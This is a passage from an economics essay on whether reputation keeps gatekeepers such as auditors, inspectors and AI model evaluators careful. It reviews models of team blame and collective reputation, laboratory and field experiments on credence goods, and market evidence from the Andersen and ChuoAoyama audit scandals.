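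That push is strongest for a private evaluator that needs the developer's fees or cooperation. A government institute also needs developers' cooperation, but it answers to ministers, who would have to explain a disaster to the public, so its position is somewhat closer to the drug regulator's.

### When several gatekeepers share the blame

Even a public disaster may do little to discipline gatekeepers if several of them approved the same thing. The basic result comes from Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), which considers a team whose members divide everything they produce among themselves, when outsiders can observe the total but not each member's contribution.

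If any one of three partners worked an extra week, it would take effort worth $60,000 to that partner and add $100,000 to their joint income. The week is worth working, but a partner who gets a third of the income receives only about $33,000 for it and so doesn't work it. Changing the shares can't make all three willing, because each would need at least 60% of the income he or she added, and three such shares come to 180%. Holmström proved that no way of dividing the whole output among the members can make all of them work as hard as they should. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, explains the intuition that a shirker enjoys all of the saved effort but bears only part of the lost output. *Hidden action in hierarchies*, a chapter of the 1992 book *Managerial Dilemmas*, quotes Holmström's remark that members can hide "behind the uncertainty concerning who was at fault".

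Suppose three evaluators each examine a model for a different danger. All three approve it, a disaster follows, and outsiders cannot tell whose tests should have caught the problem. In the inspection example, carelessness saved $200,000 a job but cost about $437,000 in expected future business if 30% of missed hazards surfaced after three years and people always traced them to the inspector, so by the diligence condition care was more profitable.

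If three evaluators split that loss equally, each expects to lose about $146,000, which is too little to make care worthwhile for any of them. With two evaluators, each would expect to lose $219,000, which is just enough.

Overlapping tests weaken the incentive further. If the other two evaluators look for the same danger, and each would independently catch half of what the first one missed, then the first one's carelessness adds only 2.5 percentage points, instead of 10, to the chance that all three miss it. Even if the first evaluator took the full blame, its expected loss would fall to $109,000. The overlap partly makes up for this by protecting the public, but much of that protection disappears if every evaluator relies on the others to catch its mistakes.

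#### Blaming everyone

Holmström's solution was to punish the whole team. If output falls short, every member gets nothing, so each bears the full loss from shirking. Clients could do the same by deserting all three evaluators after any disaster. Each evaluator would then expect to lose $437,000 from carelessness, so its incentive to be careful would be as strong as if it worked alone.

Reputation is well suited to this kind of punishment in one way, because evaluators that lose their clients cannot agree among themselves to reverse the loss. A team that has agreed to throw away its income after a poor result, by contrast, will be tempted to cancel the agreement and share the money. If the members promise the money to an outsider instead, the outsider will want them to fail.

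Rasmusen also found that if a team's members dislike risk enough, it can punish one scapegoat chosen at random instead of everyone. A cautious person fears a one-in-three chance of a large loss more than a certain loss a third the size. A "massacre", which punishes everyone except one member chosen at random, works in a wider range of cases because it is a bigger gamble.

Group punishment involves little injustice in either author's argument, because in the simplest version output depends only on effort, so if everyone works properly, the group meets its target and nobody is punished. Evaluators can be blamed even when everyone works properly. In the inspection example, careful work still misses a hazard on 5% of jobs, and 30% of those misses surface, so a careful evaluator working alone would be blamed on 1.5% of jobs. If it shared every job with two equally careful evaluators and clients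 blamed all three for any failure, it would be blamed on about 4.4%. The extra blame, all of it for the other evaluators' misses, would cost it about $430,000 a job in expected future business, more than twice the cost of the care itself.

An evaluator in that position would have good reason to check its partners' work, which is useful. But it would also have reason to avoid shared jobs, or to raise its prices so much that developers hired only one evaluator.

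Clients may also be unwilling to punish anyone when they cannot tell who was at fault. Li and Schnedler (2024), in *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, modelled a manager who would rather let the guilty go than punish the innocent. The manager formally makes every member of a team responsible for a project that needs work from at least two people. Any member could make it succeed by taking charge and asking the others for help. If it fails, the manager cannot tell who should have taken charge and therefore blames nobody. The members foresee this, so none of them takes charge.

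In the model, naming one person in advance to take the blame solves the problem, but only if the manager cannot blame anyone else. Otherwise the appointment changes nothing. The person named also has to be able to get the others to contribute. A lead evaluator who takes the blame for a joint assessment, for example, would need some power over the organisations that ran the other tests.

#### A reputation that belongs to the whole profession

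If clients cannot tell evaluators apart, they may form an opinion of the profession as a whole. Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993) studies how a shared reputation affects a group's members. Some members are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists who cheat if it pays. Each member deals with a new client in every period. The client may have heard about the member's past cheating, and otherwise has to judge the member by what the group is like.

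In the simplest version a client learns of a cheat's past with probability *x*. Let *G* be the gain from cheating, *B − b* the extra benefit from being trusted with valuable work, and *δ* the weight that a member gives to the next period. Opportunists can stay honest if

*G < x × δ × (B − b)*

This resembles the diligence condition and fails in the same way. If *x* is close to zero, nobody has a reason to protect the group's reputation, because each member would bear the burden of doing so while all shared the benefit. If clients could see every member's past perfectly, they would have no use for the group's reputation, so it matters only between those extremes.

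In this model, the same group can settle into either of two states. If most members are honest, clients trust anyone they have heard nothing bad about, so a clean record is valuable and opportunists behave honestly to keep it. If most members cheat, clients distrust even those with clean records. Opportunists then gain nothing from honesty, so they cheat too, which confirms the clients' distrust.

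Moving from the good state to the bad one can be much easier than moving back. Tirole supposes that cheating becomes so profitable for one period that everyone does it. Their records are then stained, so they have less to gain from honesty and keep cheating. New members arrive with clean records, but clients can't tell that they are new and suspect them too. If that suspicion lasts long enough, the newcomers do better by cheating, and the next newcomers face the same problem. The group can remain corrupt after everyone who took part in the original episode has left, and a single period of strict enforcement doesn't repair it.

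For evaluators, this means a scandal at one could make careful work less rewarding for all the others, including organisations founded later. Tirole's second version of the model is more hopeful. Car buyers don't know who assembled a car and judge only the brand, but the manufacturer can observe its workers to some extent and dismiss the careless ones. The buyers' reaction to the brand then gives the manufacturer a reason to find the person at fault. Independent evaluators have no common employer, so this would work for them only if some organisation could inspect their individual work and exclude those who did it badly.

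## What controlled experiments show

Researchers can use formal models to calculate how large a penalty would have to be, but the models assume that gatekeepers and clients respond as predicted. An experimenter can change one condition, such as whether customers recognise a seller who let them down, and watch what people do. Few experiments have used real gatekeepers. Most used students or repair shops, whose customers struggle to judge the work, as readers of an audit report do. The most realistic is a trial with working environmental auditors in India.

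### Reputation when customers see only part of the work

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter had 936 undergraduates play buyers and sellers of a credence good in 2011. As in car repair, only the seller knew whether a buyer's problem was minor or serious, and the two were equally likely. A cheap service cost the seller 2 points and fixed only minor problems. A thorough service cost 6 and fixed both kinds. Any successful repair was worth 10 points to the buyer. Sellers posted a price for each service, buyers decided whether to buy, and anyone who did not trade received 1.6 points. Each group of four buyers and four sellers played 16 rounds.

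With no safeguards, a seller could give the cheap service to a buyer with a serious problem (undertreatment) or charge for the thorough service after supplying the cheap one (overcharging). The experimenters added four conditions in every combination. Liability made undertreatment impossible, and verifiability made overcharging impossible. Competition let buyers choose among the four sellers instead of facing one at random. Reputation gave each seller a fixed identity, so buyers could remember how that seller had treated them, but they never learned how other buyers had fared.

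| Condition | Buyers who traded | Serious problems undertreated | Overcharging | Possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 45% | 53% | 88% | 18% |
| Reputation only | 63% | 56% | 62% | 27% |
| Competition only | 73% | 73% | 79% | 13% |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 64% | 62% | 14% |
| Liability only | 82% | impossible | 75% | 84% |

Reputation on its own brought in more customers and reduced overcharging, but it did not reduce undertreatment. Sellers' average profit rose from 2.69 to 3.21 points a round. Buyers averaged 0.75 points with reputation and 1.00 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Both figures are below the 1.6 points buyers would have had by never trading. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that reputation building may even have hurt buyers by making them too trusting.

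One likely reason for the split result is that buyers always saw the price they paid but only sometimes saw poor work. A seller who gave everyone the cheap service left half of them satisfied, because half had only a minor problem. The other half found out at once that their problem hadn't been fixed. In the markets without liability or reputation, 57% of buyers bought again in the next round if the last seller had fixed their problem, compared with 32% if the seller had undertreated them. Their next seller was a different one three times out of four, so honest sellers lost sales because of what others had done, much as in Tirole's model of collective reputation.

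Huck, Lünser and Tyran had earlier found much larger effects of reputation in a similar game where buyers always discovered poor quality. Cheating could go unnoticed in Dulleck and colleagues' game, which they offer as one possible explanation for their weak result. The comparison is only suggestive because the games differed in other ways. Huck and colleagues also found that sellers treated buyers who knew every seller's full history no better than buyers who knew only their own experiences, so sharing experiences may add little when customers always discover poor quality themselves.

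There is a hint of the same pattern in the 2011 experiment. When buyers could see which service they had received, the undertreatment rate was 38% with reputation and 60% without it. These buyers could notice, before being harmed, that a seller always supplied the cheap service. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant in a simple comparison, but a regression on all the data found that reputation and verifiability together reduced undertreatment.

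Liability had by far the strongest effect, but the software enforced it perfectly and at no cost. In a real court, the customer has to have noticed the failure and be able to prove who caused it. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, give the example of a car that shows the same symptoms a few weeks after a repair. A longer liability period would cover that case, but the car could also break down for other reasons during that time. Legal liability therefore has some of the same problems with hidden errors and uncertain causes as reputation.

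The students knew that the game would end after 16 rounds, and standard theory predicted that reputation alone would have no effect on self-interested players, so the experiment was a hard test for reputation. Students may also differ from professionals. In a survey of credence-goods experiments, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017) describe a follow-up that put 96 car mechanics in the seller's role and compared them with 140 students. The comparison, which did not cover reputation, found that the two groups responded similarly to liability and verifiability, although the mechanics did more unnecessary work.

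Low prices can keep reputation from deterring cheating, as Klein and Leffler's model predicts. In *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets* (Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, 2013), experts could build reputations, but they committed significantly more fraud when they competed on price than when prices were fixed.

### Promising a garage more business

Schneider (2012), in *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services*, tested how reputation affects working mechanics. In 91 undercover visits, researchers took a car with known faults to garages, posing either as customers who might return or as customers who never would. If reputation worked through repeat business, the customers who might return should have received better service.

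A blog post, *Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012), describes 40 of these visits. Schneider loosened the battery cable, drained some of the coolant, told each garage that the car sometimes would not start and asked for a thorough inspection. 27 garages found the loose cable. Only 11 mentioned the coolant, although low coolant can ruin an engine. Ten recommended expensive and plainly unnecessary work, such as a new starter motor.

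The prospect of repeat business did not significantly improve the repairs, but it did affect the diagnosis fee, the part of the service that customers can easily compare. The low coolant was a latent hazard. If the engine failed months later, the owner might never connect the failure with an inspection that had found nothing wrong. In the diligence condition, a returning customer raises *L*, the profit at stake, but does little to raise the chance that anyone traces the error.

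That explanation doesn't account for all 13 of the 40 garages that missed the loose cable, the fault the customer had complained about and would notice again the next time the car failed to start. Some of those mechanics were probably careless or unskilled, and the prospect of future business would not have made them better at finding faults during that visit. The sample was also small. If half of the visits offered the prospect of repeat business and half did not, and that prospect reduced the rate of unnecessary repairs from 50% to 35%, a standard significance test on 91 visits would miss the effect about two times in three.

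By contrast, German data suggest that repeat business does discourage overcharging. Rasch and Waibel (2015), in *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?*, used the German Automobile Association's undercover tests of 124 garages. They treated closeness to a motorway as a sign that a garage had fewer regular customers, and found that such garages were more likely to charge for repairs they had not done. But only six of the 124 overcharged, and garages near motorways may differ in other ways.

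#### Changing what the customer can notice

In a 2013 experiment with Athens taxi drivers, which Kerschbamer and Sutter describe in their survey, Balafoutas and colleagues varied how likely passengers were to notice being cheated. Three undercover passengers took the same route at nearly the same time, for 348 rides in total. One posed as a local, another as a Greek who did not know the city and the third as a foreigner.

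Taxi drivers in Athens took both the foreigner and the Greek stranger on longer detours than the local. They overcharged foreigners on 23% of rides and Greek passengers on 6%. Foreigners were less likely to know the tariff rules, although some drivers may simply have been more willing to cheat them. A greater willingness to cheat foreigners doesn't explain the detours, which were about as long for the Greek stranger. Reputation had almost no role, because Athens has about 14,000 taxi drivers and a passenger was unlikely to meet the same one again. The experiment shows that experts adjust their conduct to what they think a customer can detect. Many drivers were honest even with foreigners, charging 77% of them correctly.

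The passenger's willingness to object also seems to have mattered in a later Athens experiment. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that drivers overcharged 37% of passengers who said their employer would reimburse them, against 20% of the others. Someone who is not harmed by an error has less reason to look for it or complain. A company is in a similar position when it hires a gatekeeper whose mistakes would mostly harm other people.

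Reputation does seem to help where customers can share what they see. *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (2023), a field experiment with repair shops, found that online ratings helped customers find sellers who did appropriate work at reasonable prices. Ratings were particularly useful on sites that filtered out untrustworthy reviews. Reviewers can report whether a machine works again and what the repair cost, but a shop's rating cannot reflect a hazard that none of them has noticed.

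### Sellers who earn more from inaccurate certificates

Unlike a mechanic, who diagnoses the fault and also sells the repair, a certifier only gives a verdict. In *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers*, Dmitry Shapiro and Tri Phu Vu (2025) studied how sellers fare when that verdict is unreliable. Two competing sellers each knew the quality of their own product and could pay for a certificate, then publish or withhold it. The certificate was always right in some versions, while in others it was right with a fixed probability and otherwise showed a quality drawn at random.

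A buyer who allows correctly for such errors should adjust extreme grades towards the average. Suppose quality ranges evenly from 80 to 100, all sellers publish their certificates, and a certificate is right 70% of the time. A product with a grade of 100 then has an expected quality of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 90, or 97. A product with a grade of 80 has an expected quality of 83.

Sellers nevertheless earned more with inaccurate certificates than with accurate ones. The gain was modest when quality ranged from 50 to 100 and sizeable when it ranged from 80 to 100. When two products are nearly the same, accurate certificates reveal the similarity, and the sellers have to compete on price. Random errors make the products look different, which lets one seller charge more.

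In the model, this should not happen if buyers know the error rate, allow for it correctly and care only about average quality. It can happen if buyers especially dislike disappointment. Shapiro and Vu also think it likely that buyers in the experiment held different beliefs about what a noisy certificate was worth. Higher profits are consistent with either explanation, so the experiment leaves open whether buyers allowed properly for certifier error. It provides more direct evidence about demand for accuracy. The certifier was software with no reputation to protect, but its clients would have had reason to prefer a less accurate one, and in most markets clients choose the certifier.

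### Auditors and back-checks in Gujarat

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat choose and pay their own environmental auditors, so an auditor who reports a violation risks losing the client. Under a scheme that the state's High Court set up in 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute must have an audit every year and send the report to the state regulator. Auditors visit the plant, measure its emissions and compare them with the legal limits.

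Customers in a similar market reward leniency. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001) found that Californian drivers were 30% more likely to return to an emissions inspector that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the Gujarat regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half stayed in the ordinary system. For the rest, the experimenters changed several things at once:

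- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient one or dismiss a strict one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, so the money no longer came directly from the plant.
- Independent engineers back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, which means that they repeated the measurements at the same plant soon after the audit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

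The experimenters also had engineers take independent readings at plants in the ordinary system to check the usual audits. For particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the independent readings put the figure at 59%. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, they missed at least 88% of the plants over the limit. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, which is hard to explain by bad equipment or haste, since honest mistakes would have fallen on both sides of it.

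Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one. These auditors had the same training at every plant, and the same name and career at stake, so a general concern for reputation should have produced similar reports under both systems. The systems differed in who chose the auditor, who paid and whether anyone would repeat the measurement.

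Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others. If pollution levels follow a bell curve, a reduction of that size would move a plant from the median to about the 42nd percentile. The largest reductions came from the plants that had polluted most, which had the most to lose from a regulator with accurate readings.

The main difficulty is that the plants got all the changes together, which makes the effect of each hard to isolate. Random assignment and central payment removed the auditor's reason to please the plant, back-checks made false readings visible, and the bonus gave the auditor a reason to be accurate. Random assignment alone might have been enough. The bonus started a year after the rest, so the experimenters could compare the two years, but other things may also have changed by then, such as the auditors' experience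 of being caught. The bonus also depended on the back-checks, because paying for accuracy requires a second measurement to compare with the first.

The experimenters had largely replaced the market's judgment with their own checks and payments. The improvement therefore also did not come mainly from reputation in the usual sense, where plants and investors learn which auditors are truthful and take their business to them. The trial is strong evidence that a market in which clients choose the gatekeeper can produce mostly false reports, and that making errors visible, combined with the right pay, can fix this. It is weaker evidence that visibility alone would be enough. Pollution is also unusually easy to check, because an engineer can return to the same chimney and take another reading.

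### Why people reward a lucky escape

Back-checks expose errors before they do visible harm. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) gives reasons to doubt that outsiders would hold such errors against anyone.

Researchers asked people, including business students, NASA staff and employees of space contractors, to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. Everyone read about the same decisions, in which the manager had cut corners under time pressure, but the ending varied. In one version, the mission went smoothly. In another, the spacecraft developed a serious problem soon after launch but survived because of the way it happened to be facing the sun. In the third, it had the same problem but faced the wrong way and was lost.

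Raters judged the manager about as favorably after the near miss as after the success, but much less favorably after the failure. The near miss and the failure differed only in the position of the sun, and the manager had made the same decisions and had the same problem in both.

A failed mission is some evidence of bad management when nobody can see how the manager works. These raters had read how the manager worked, so the outcome should have changed their ratings very little. If anything, the near miss should have lowered the ratings, because it showed that the corner-cutting had left a real fault in the spacecraft.

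Dillon and Tinsley explain the pattern by arguing that people count a near miss as a success because nothing bad happened, and so take it as evidence that the system can cope. In a second set of experiments, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover on through a forecast storm. Learning that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed made the danger feel smaller and made participants more willing to drive on, although everyone had the same figures for the chance of damage.

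Exposing a gatekeeper's error may therefore not be enough to damage their reputation. If an inspector passes faulty wiring and an electrician finds it before it starts a fire, the error is public and easy to trace, but people may still think well of the inspector because there was no fire. The experiment did not test this directly. The raters judged a fictional manager and had nothing at stake, and a client choosing an inspector might be less forgiving. A missed fault may also look worse for an inspector, whose whole job is to find faults, than for a manager.

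### Who takes the blame for a delegated decision

*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) studied how people assign responsibility after real losses. In laboratory groups of four, the first player could choose 5 points for everyone, choose 9 each for the first two players and 1 each for the other two, or let the second player decide between these splits. Afterwards, one of the two players with no say could pay a small cost to take points away from the others.

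When the first player imposed the unfair split directly, that player took most of the punishment. If the first player delegated and the second chose the unfair split, the punishment fell mainly on the second, even though the first had gained just as much and could have guaranteed an equal split. Players seem to have expected this, since more than half of the first players delegated when punishment was possible, compared with fewer than one in five when it was not.

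Even though the players knew exactly who had done what, they mostly blamed whoever made the last choice. A gatekeeper that only gives advice may therefore escape much of the blame for a client's bad decision, while one that can veto the decision would attract more. The experiment had no advisers and tested neither case. It also concerned deliberate selfishness, and people may judge a gatekeeper that failed to look hard enough quite differently from a player who knowingly took someone else's points.

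This gives defenders of reputation some encouragement. The players with no say gave up their own money to punish people they would not deal with again, so a penalty does not need much organisation when responsibility is clear.

### Where the designs agree and how laboratory stakes differ

In the student market and the garages, reputation or repeat business affected the price or fee, which customers could see, but had no clear effect on poor work that could stay hidden. In the taxi experiment, drivers cheated more when passengers were less able to notice. In Gujarat, auditors wrote better reports when they knew that someone might repeat their measurements. The designs differ enough that a flaw in one is unlikely to explain the results of the others.

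The experimental results are less consistent on how people react once they know of an error. Buyers in the student market punished sellers in general for one seller's bad work, raters forgave a manager who had been lucky, and players in the delegation game punished the person who had made the final choice. In each case people reacted to a visible event, and the gatekeeper's share of the responsibility had little effect on their reaction.

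In the student market, a seller who undertreated a buyer saved 4 points, worth 1 euro. Losing a later sale cost the seller at most about 4.4 points at a typical price of 8. Losing the buyer could therefore outweigh the saving only if that buyer would otherwise have bought from the seller at least about once more. In the reputation condition, a buyer met each seller about once every four rounds and bought 63% of the time. With five or fewer rounds left, undertreatment was therefore profitable even if the buyer never returned.

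Partners in an audit firm have far more to lose than students in an experiment, so they might guard against risks that a student would ignore with only a euro at stake. These experiments cannot rule that out, because in none of them could a rare disaster destroy a firm. Such an experiment would be hard to run, since the disaster would have to be real and might not happen for twenty years.

The Gujarat auditors are the best available test of this objection because their livelihoods depended on their work. They still passed most of the plants that broke the particulate limit. The more immediate threat to their business was a client who wanted a clean report.

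## What market records show about hidden errors and exposed ones

Unlike laboratory games, market records cover firms whose whole business is at stake. Their main weakness is that they usually include only the errors that surfaced, so the number that stayed hidden is unknown. Corporate fraud in the United States is a partial exception, because the collapse of one audit firm brought some companies under much closer scrutiny than others.

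### How much fraud stays hidden

Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001, including Enron. After Enron's fraud came out, Andersen collapsed and its other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to search the old accounts carefully. Journalists and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) were also looking for similar frauds. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used this scrutiny as a natural experiment in *How pervasive is corporate fraud*. If Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies, then the extra fraud found among them implies that comparable fraud elsewhere went undetected.

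The study compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million, and counted misconduct that began before December 2001 and surfaced by the end of 2003. One measure was restatements, which are corrections to a company's published accounts, excluding clerical errors. The results imply that about 14.4% of the former Andersen clients restated, against 4.9% of the others. If misreporting was equally common in both groups and the extra scrutiny of former Andersen clients found all of theirs, ordinary scrutiny found 4.9 of every 14.4 cases, or 34%.

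| Type of misconduct | Cases that surfaced | Estimated share that ordinary scrutiny finds |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that an auditor helped expose | 21 | 29% |
| Restatements | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud lawsuits by shareholders | 63 | 47% |
| Enforcement releases by the Securities and Exchange Commission | 59 | 52% |

The best estimate is 33% (95% confidence interval, 24% to 45%). It comes from the first two rows because they cover the kinds of misconduct a new auditor is most likely to find. From this estimate, Dyck and colleagues calculate that about 10% of large American companies were committing securities fraud in an average year. These frauds are alleged, since the companies settled before any court ruled on their intent.

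The confidence interval accounts for chance but not for mistaken assumptions. One assumption is that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other auditors' clients. In the three years before the collapse, they did no worse on most measures, including two accounting scores designed to detect manipulation that nobody has caught. They restated slightly more often (16.4% against 13.7%), but that could be due to chance. If the difference was real and Andersen's clients were about 20% more prone to misreporting, the estimate for restatements would rise from 34% to 40%.

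The other assumption is that the extra scrutiny found all the fraud, which is unlikely. About a quarter of Andersen's clients kept their audit partners, who had moved to new firms and had little reason to expose fraud they had missed. If the scrutiny found only 80% of the fraud, the share that surfaces in normal times would be about 27%, not 33%. Enron also made people more suspicious of companies that Andersen had never audited, so ordinary scrutiny was probably stricter than usual in those years. Both problems mean that the true share is lower, so Dyck and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper limit.

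They also checked whether the new auditors had merely found frauds early that would have come out anyway. If so, the former Andersen clients should have had fewer frauds left to find from 2004 to 2006 than the comparison group. The two groups had similar rates in those years, although some of the numbers were small. The estimate for restatements stayed between 30% and 40% when they left out one industry or region at a time. The estimate for frauds that auditors exposed was less stable, as one might expect with only 21 cases, and doubled to 59% when they left out communications and transport companies.

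Other methods give a wider range of estimates. Dyck and colleagues cite a statistical model by Anastasia Zakolyukina that put the chance of detecting accounting manipulation at 6%. The difference matters for the diligence condition, in which *s* is the chance that a missed hazard surfaces. In the inspection example, with exposure after three years, an *s* of 33% would make care worthwhile if people traced at least 42% of the exposed errors to the inspector. At 6%, care would not be worthwhile even if people traced every exposed error to the inspector.

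For an auditor's own errors, *s* is probably somewhat lower than the share of all frauds that surface, because that share includes frauds that auditors caught. If 33 of every 100 frauds surfaced and auditors caught five of those, they would have missed 95 frauds, of which 28, or 29%, surfaced.

Auditors play a smaller part in exposing fraud than their job suggests. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that detection relied more on employees, the media and industry regulators than on auditors, investors or the Securities and Exchange Commission. People were more likely to come forward if they had access to information or the prospect of a monetary reward. Reputation generally seemed a weak incentive, except for journalists in large cases. Auditors have a particular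 reason to hesitate, because reporting a long-running fraud reveals that they missed it earlier.

### What exposure cost a Japanese auditor

Andersen's collapse is a poor test of whether reputation disciplines auditors. *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) cites earlier research finding that 95% of the clients that left Andersen did so after prosecutors indicted it in March 2002, when its survival was in doubt. American investors can also sue auditors for large sums, so a client might leave a disgraced auditor because the auditor could no longer pay damages, regardless of the quality of its audits.

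Skinner and Srinivasan found a case without those complications in Japan, where investors hardly ever sued auditors. ChuoAoyama was one of the country's largest audit firms and belonged to PricewaterhouseCoopers' (PwC) international network. Its client Kanebo, a cosmetics company, announced in April 2005 that it had overstated its income by about 200 billion yen, or $1.9 billion, over five years. Prosecutors searched ChuoAoyama's offices that summer and later arrested four of its auditors. In March 2006 the accused auditors pleaded guilty.

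In May 2006 the Japanese financial regulator ordered ChuoAoyama to stop auditing for two months from July. Around the same time, PwC announced it would set up a smaller, supposedly better firm called Aarata. The rest of ChuoAoyama became Misuzu.

| Financial year | Listed clients | Share of clients that changed auditor |
|---|---|---|
| To March 2005 | 471 | 1.5% |
| To March 2006 | 469 | 1.7% |
| To March 2007 | 362 | 23.7% |

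The last row includes 52 clients that moved to Aarata. Skinner and Srinivasan did not count these moves as changes of auditor. At the other large audit firms, only 1.2% of clients changed auditor that year.

This is the best evidence that reputation can hurt a gatekeeper when its failure is public and people know who was responsible. The auditors had confessed, so attribution was as clear as it ever gets. Skinner and Srinivasan also ruled out two other explanations fairly convincingly:

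- **Clients might have feared that the firm would close.** But none left between the end of the suspension and mid-December 2006, when news broke of accounting irregularities at another client, Nikko Cordial. Only after that scandal did PwC decide to close Misuzu.
- **Clients might have been following their usual audit partners to new firms.** Partners in Japan sign audit reports by name, and not one client that left for a rival network in 2006 had the same signatory before and after. When Misuzu was closing a year later, and clients had no choice, between 27% and 54% of those that moved kept a signatory, depending on the new firm.

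The clients that left also had the most reason to care about their auditor's reputation. Larger companies and those with high share prices relative to their assets were more likely to leave, while companies whose president or chairman was a major shareholder tended to stay. Murase, Numata and Takeda likewise found in *REPUTATION OF LOW-QUALITY BIG 4 AND NON-BIG 4 AUDITORS* that former ChuoAoyama clients more concerned about reputation tended to leave Misuzu.

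The timing of clients' departures gives less support to the view that reputation disciplines auditors. Kanebo's announcement, the prosecutors' search and the arrests were all public before the end of March 2006, yet ChuoAoyama had lost almost no clients by then. The calendar may explain part of the delay, because Japanese companies could settle on a new auditor before their annual meetings in June, and the arrests came just after the 2005 meetings. But the size of the fraud was known in April 2005, in time for those meetings. Chuo, the larger of the two firms that had merged to form ChuoAoyama, had also failed to stop frauds at three other companies, yet ChuoAoyama audited about 21% of listed Japanese companies in every financial year from 2001 to 2005.

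The suspension may have led clients to leave ChuoAoyama by making it cheaper to change auditor. Changing is expensive because the new auditor has to learn the client's business. The suspension forced clients to look for a temporary replacement, so they had already paid part of that cost when they decided whether to return. This fits Barnett's argument about switching costs, since clients left in large numbers after a regulator had, perhaps unintentionally, reduced those costs. Skinner and Srinivasan acknowledge that the suspension might have led clients to switch for reasons unrelated to audit quality.

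Most clients came back anyway. Of the 453 whose decisions Skinner and Srinivasan could date, 155 moved permanently to another firm, including Aarata. Another 199 hired a temporary auditor and then returned, and 99 returned after two months without an auditor. PwC also kept some of the most valuable clients, including Toyota and Sony, by moving them to Aarata. Weighted by clients' market value, PwC's firms' share of the Japanese market fell only from 24% to 21% in the first year.

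Investors reacted weakly too. If they had thought that ChuoAoyama's failures made its other clients' accounts less reliable, those clients' shares should have fallen on bad news about the firm. Skinner and Srinivasan found that, in the three days around each of eleven events, the shares did about 0.15% a day worse than expected, which was barely distinguishable from chance. Numata and Takeda (2010), in *Stock market reactions to audit failure in Japan*, found significant falls using fewer events and a different statistical method. The effect of news that leaks out over two years is hard to detect in share prices, so the weak result doesn't prove that investors were indifferent.

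#### Combining exposure with the chance of exposure

ChuoAoyama lost about a quarter of its clients because its error surfaced. The American estimates for fraud and detection allow a rough calculation of whether the prospect of such a loss would keep an auditor careful, although conditions in Japan may have been different.

Suppose a firm with 469 clients skimps on one audit. If the client is committing fraud, skimping raises the chance of missing it by 10 percentage points. Since 10% of companies are committing fraud, skimping causes one extra missed fraud in every 100 such audits. If a third of missed frauds surface and each one costs the firm 23.7% of its clients, or 111, the expected loss is

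*0.01 × 0.33 × 111 ≈ 0.37 clients*

A client may stay with its auditor for decades, so a third of the future profit from one client could easily exceed what the auditor saves by doing one careless audit. Reputation would then be enough to keep a large firm careful, even though two-thirds of frauds stay hidden.

But the calculation assumes that every fraud that surfaces damages the auditor as much as Kanebo damaged ChuoAoyama. If only one in ten does, the expected loss is 0.04 clients, and skimping is probably profitable. Evidence from other cases is mixed. Skinner and Srinivasan report that KPMG lost an unusual number of German clients in 2002 after a fraud at the technology company ComROAD. They also cite Lennox's study of British audit failures from 1987 to 1994, which found that clients generally did not drop the auditors involved. Researchers studied ChuoAoyama because its scandal was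 so severe, which means its losses are probably close to the most that a large auditor suffers while staying in business.

### When the people harmed are not customers

Kanebo's fraud mainly harmed its investors, and ChuoAoyama's other clients had their own investors to reassure. But many of the hazards that gatekeepers miss harm people who have no dealings with the gatekeeper or the firm it approved. Several studies of ordinary companies suggest that the reputational penalty is much smaller when the victims are outsiders like these.

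Economists usually estimate that penalty from share prices. They measure how far a company's market value falls when news of its misconduct comes out, adjust for movements in the whole market, and subtract fines, compensation and other legal costs. What remains should reflect the business that investors expect the company to lose. If a company's value falls by £50 million and it pays £5 million in fines and compensation, the estimated reputational loss is £45 million.

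*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties, leaving almost no loss to attribute to reputation. A summary of the study by the asset manager Mirova, published under the same title, gives the sample as 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with fines documented for 148. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis, confirmed the result, and found no significant reputational penalty in more recent data either.

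Financial fraud is very different from pollution in its effect on reputation. Dyck and colleagues cite an estimate by Karpoff and two co-authors that exposure costs a fraudulent company about 25% of its market value, almost all of it through lost reputation. Customers who learn that a factory polluted a river can still expect its steel to be sound, but customers, suppliers and lenders who learn that a company has lied to its investors have reason to wonder whether it will lie to them too.

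These American estimates are hard to make accurately because news of misconduct often comes out in stages over several years, from rumours of an investigation to private lawsuits. Measuring only one stage misses part of the loss, but adding up all the stages may include losses caused by unrelated news.

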